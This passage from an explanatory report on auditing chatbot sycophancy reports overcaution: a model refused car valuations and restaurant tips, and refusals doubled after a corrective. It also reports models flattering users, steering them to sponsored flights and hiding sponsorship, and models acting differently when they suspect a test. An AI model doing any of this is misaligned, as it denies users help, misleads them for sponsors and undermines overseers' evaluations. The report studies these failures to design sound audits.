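5. Give the replies to judges who don't know which version they are reading. Someone first has to cut phrases such as "I can see how excited you are", which would give it away.

Each version needs to be run many times. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) collected 20 replies to each question. They point out that if a model gives in to the user 20% of the time, a tester who records only its most likely answer will conclude that it never gives in.

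The company may also have changed the chatbot for other reasons during the year. If the company can switch the corrective off, the auditor should test the chatbot with and without it in the same week. Otherwise, the auditor can test a similar chatbot that the rule doesn't cover and see whether its advice changed too.

The commercial versions of the test are harder to set up. An auditor with access to the underlying model can write the lender's instruction, but that shows only how the model would treat a sponsor, not whether the deployer has one. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that no rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts and that there is no standard way to do so. The auditor therefore needs the power to see the deployer's real instructions.

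### Reading a smaller gap

In this invented example, an auditor puts 400 plans to a chatbot, once with a keen user and once with a reluctant one. Before the corrective, the chatbot endorses the plan 62% of the time when the user favours it and 41% of the time when he doesn't, a gap of 21 percentage points. If we treat the two groups of replies as independent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 400) ≈ 0.07

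and the 95% interval is about 14 to 28 points. Both groups contain the same plans, so an analysis that compares them plan by plan will usually be more precise. If the chatbot endorsed 100 plans only for the keen user and 16 only for the reluctant one, the interval would be about 16 to 26.

After the corrective the gap is 8 points, but refusals have doubled.

| | Endorses the plan | Advises against it | Refuses to advise |
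|---|---|---|---|
| Before, keen user | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Before, reluctant user | 41% | 46% | 13% |
| After, keen user | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| After, reluctant user | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The chatbot warns 25% of keen users, the same share as before the corrective. The gap shrank because the chatbot now refuses to answer in some cases where it used to agree. Calculating the gap without the refusals would hide this, because that gap also falls, from 24 points to 11.

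A user with a flawed plan may be better off with a refusal than with praise, but a refusal deprives a user with a sound plan of useful help. The auditor should therefore count refusals separately for sound and flawed plans. If the corrective had worked as intended, more keen users with flawed plans would have received a warning, and refusals would have stayed near 13%. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since the 13-point fall in the gap has an interval of about 3 to 23 points, calculated by the same method as before.

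### Measures to report together

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Gap between keen and reluctant users | Advice that is equally bad for both |
| Gap with and without a commercial interest | A preference for the company's own products that training has built into both versions |
| Accuracy, for sound and flawed plans separately | Correct advice so hedged or so late in the reply that users overlook it |
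| Refusals and disclaimers | Whether each one was justified |
| What happened to users weeks later | Harm to people who didn't reply to the follow-up, or harm that takes years |

Research on sponsored flights shows how easily a tester could miss a commercial bias. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models handle conflicts between users and advertisers, and *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with twelve models. Each model acted as a booking assistant and could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. Depending on the model, it recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials.

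When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average for the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Asking for a table is useful for travellers, but an auditor whose test users all did so would conclude that sponsors had almost no influence. Auditors therefore need to word their questions as ordinary customers would.

Outcomes are the hardest of the five to measure. The company would have to give the corrected chatbot to randomly chosen users, then ask all users some weeks later what they did and how it turned out. Even a simple measure of outcomes can suggest a different conclusion from the choices people made. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A persuasive chatbot made participants much more likely to pick sponsored e-books than an ordinary search page did. But when the researchers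 offered participants a dollar instead of the book, they found no significant evidence that those who had used the chatbot valued their books less. Participants may still have regretted their choice a month later, which the offer could not measure.

### Existing tests of sycophancy

Developers and independent researchers already have many tests of how models respond to a user's views. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses several that measure different things:

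- SycophancyEval, which researchers at Anthropic helped to devise, asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and counts how often the model abandons it.
- A test of social sycophancy counts replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance or accept a mistaken description of the problem.
- A debate test counts how many turns of pressure it takes before the model changes sides.

A model can do well on one such test and badly on another. *PARROT* (2025) reports that scores on the different parts of Syco-bench, another sycophancy test, correlate at less than 0.3. A company that publishes only its best score may therefore mislead readers even if that score is accurate.

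Many tests also record only what happens when the user leans one way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, presents opinions followed by "Don't you agree?" and counts agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows why tests should also present the opposite opinion. A small Llama model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with users who preferred films, so it had a fairly stable preference. Testing only the first opinion would have made this look like flattery. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever the user preferred.

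Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, come closest to the paired test. They add a sentence to each question that suggests one answer or the other, leave everything else unchanged, and calculate

score = log₁₀ (rate of an answer when the user suggests it / rate when the user suggests the opposite)

The invented chatbot would score 0.18 before its corrective. On quarrels from Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, or rates about 1.3 and 3.3 times as high. Because the models reply with a single word, the method needs neither a right answer nor a judge, but it also can't show whether a model would have warned the user in a normal conversation. Counting the arguments on each side of a longer reply, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, would help show that.

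### Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tests whether AI agents keep to duties that their provider has accepted in a contract. The April 2026 version has 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. The model receives instructions based on a contract that sets out duties such as loyalty and disclosure, and on a list of what the user has authorised. Seven automatic checks test for specific behaviours, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. An AI judge then compares the whole reply with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

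Greenwood tried it on GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o as the final judge. The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. In all seven failures, it refused a reasonable request. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authority, although the user had restricted only what it could buy. It declined to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. Instructions meant to make an agent loyal can evidently make it unhelpful, so tests should also measure refusals.

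The results are much weaker evidence of loyalty, because only 2 of the 40 consumer scenarios contained a conflict of interest that the automatic check could assess. The model passed both, but a model that favoured the sponsor half the time would pass both one time in four. An earlier version of the test counted scenarios with no conflict as passes, and Greenwood corrected this. The check for confirmation still has a similar problem. The model passed it in all 40 scenarios, but its refusal to value the Honda counted as a pass only because there was no purchase to confirm.

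Greenwood presents these figures as a baseline for the method and doesn't claim they certify any product. To use the test on a corrective, an auditor would have to add many more conflicts, run the model with and without the contract, and vary what the user hopes to hear.

### Systems that disagree by reflex

A corrective can make a model stubborn, so an audit needs to include good objections as well as empty ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model gave in to such objections 33 percentage points less often after the training. But when its first answer was wrong and it then received evidence for the right one, it corrected itself about 50 percentage points less often.

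Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models suggestions that contradicted their answers. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus therefore looks much better than Sonnet if an auditor tests only whether the models resist users' opinions, but much worse if the auditor tests only whether they accept good evidence.

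In the same study, telling models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed users' mistaken beliefs. The gap may therefore reflect models treating the user's opinion as weak evidence rather than trying to win his approval. In that case the advice is just as bad for the user, but a corrective aimed at approval, such as removing thumbs-up ratings from training, might do less than its designers expect.

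Some models overcorrect for sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić found that, on contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against whatever the user suggested, and a technique that reduced sycophancy in most other models made it lean further. An auditor should treat a gap of minus 8 points as seriously as one of plus 8.

### Tests that the system recognises

A chatbot that recognises a test may be candid during it and flatter users the rest of the time. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models often suspected a test even when their instructions said they were talking to real users. Depending on the setting, they indicated it was a test 15% to 55% of the time.

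*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can count how often the model mentions a test without prompting, or ask it to tell test conversations from real ones. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only mildly reassuring. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with the users' permission, and including their spelling mistakes and digressions.

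The test should also match how people use the product. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that what a model remembers about a user steers it towards both right and wrong answers, so some test accounts need a history. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that whether a model gives in to an objection or corrects itself depends on how long its reply may be. In the tests that Gupta and colleagues examined, an objection that named a particular answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 points, so the auditor has to use identical wording before and after the corrective.

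### Judges who share the bias

If people and AI models both like agreeable replies, judges of either kind may mark flattery as good advice, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* adds that AI judges can favour replies that are longer, appear in a particular position or resemble their own.

Judges are less prone to the bias when asked a narrow question such as "Does the reply say that the café needs 40 more customers a day?" instead of "Is this good advice?" *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) instructs its judge not to count politeness and praise as agreement unless they endorse what the user believes.

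People should check a sample of an AI judge's decisions. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with the majority about as well as the people agreed with one another. Without such checks, a judge's mistakes can distort the results, as Maier and colleagues found. Their judge at first read the models' private reasoning as well as the replies, and it counted the word "sponsoring" in that reasoning as telling users about the sponsor. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

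### Cases with no agreed answer

Few personal questions have as clear an answer as the one about the café plan. An auditor can ask several qualified people to answer each case separately and keep only the cases on which nearly all of them agree. But this excludes many cases about quarrels and marriages, where flattery may do the most harm.

When a question has no right answer, a tester can check the adviser's consistency instead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) includes a test that tells the same dispute from each side and counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both people. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to sell his late mother's piano without telling his sister, and in another conversation the sister asks whether she was wrong to be furious. A chatbot that tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame has failed, regardless of who was at fault. A chatbot that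 always blames the brother would pass, so consistency can't replace accuracy where a right answer exists.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

As with other tests of AI models, a regulator should assign the auditor and pay the fee from an industry levy. The auditor should not be anyone who sells correctives for sycophancy. But a regulator that imposed the corrective will want it to have worked, so a separate body should approve the test cases and decide what counts as success before anyone sees the results.

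Voluntary ratings need the same separation. *Loyal Agents*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project with Consumer Reports, plans a neutral rating service for AI agents and also develops prototypes. The project commissioned Greenwood's test and lists him as a team member. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but someone else should rate any agent that the project or its partners build.

The auditor also needs the version of the chatbot from before the corrective. Companies often retire old models within a year or so, and after that nobody can check the "before" results. The regulator should require the company to keep the old version available until a second team has repeated the test.
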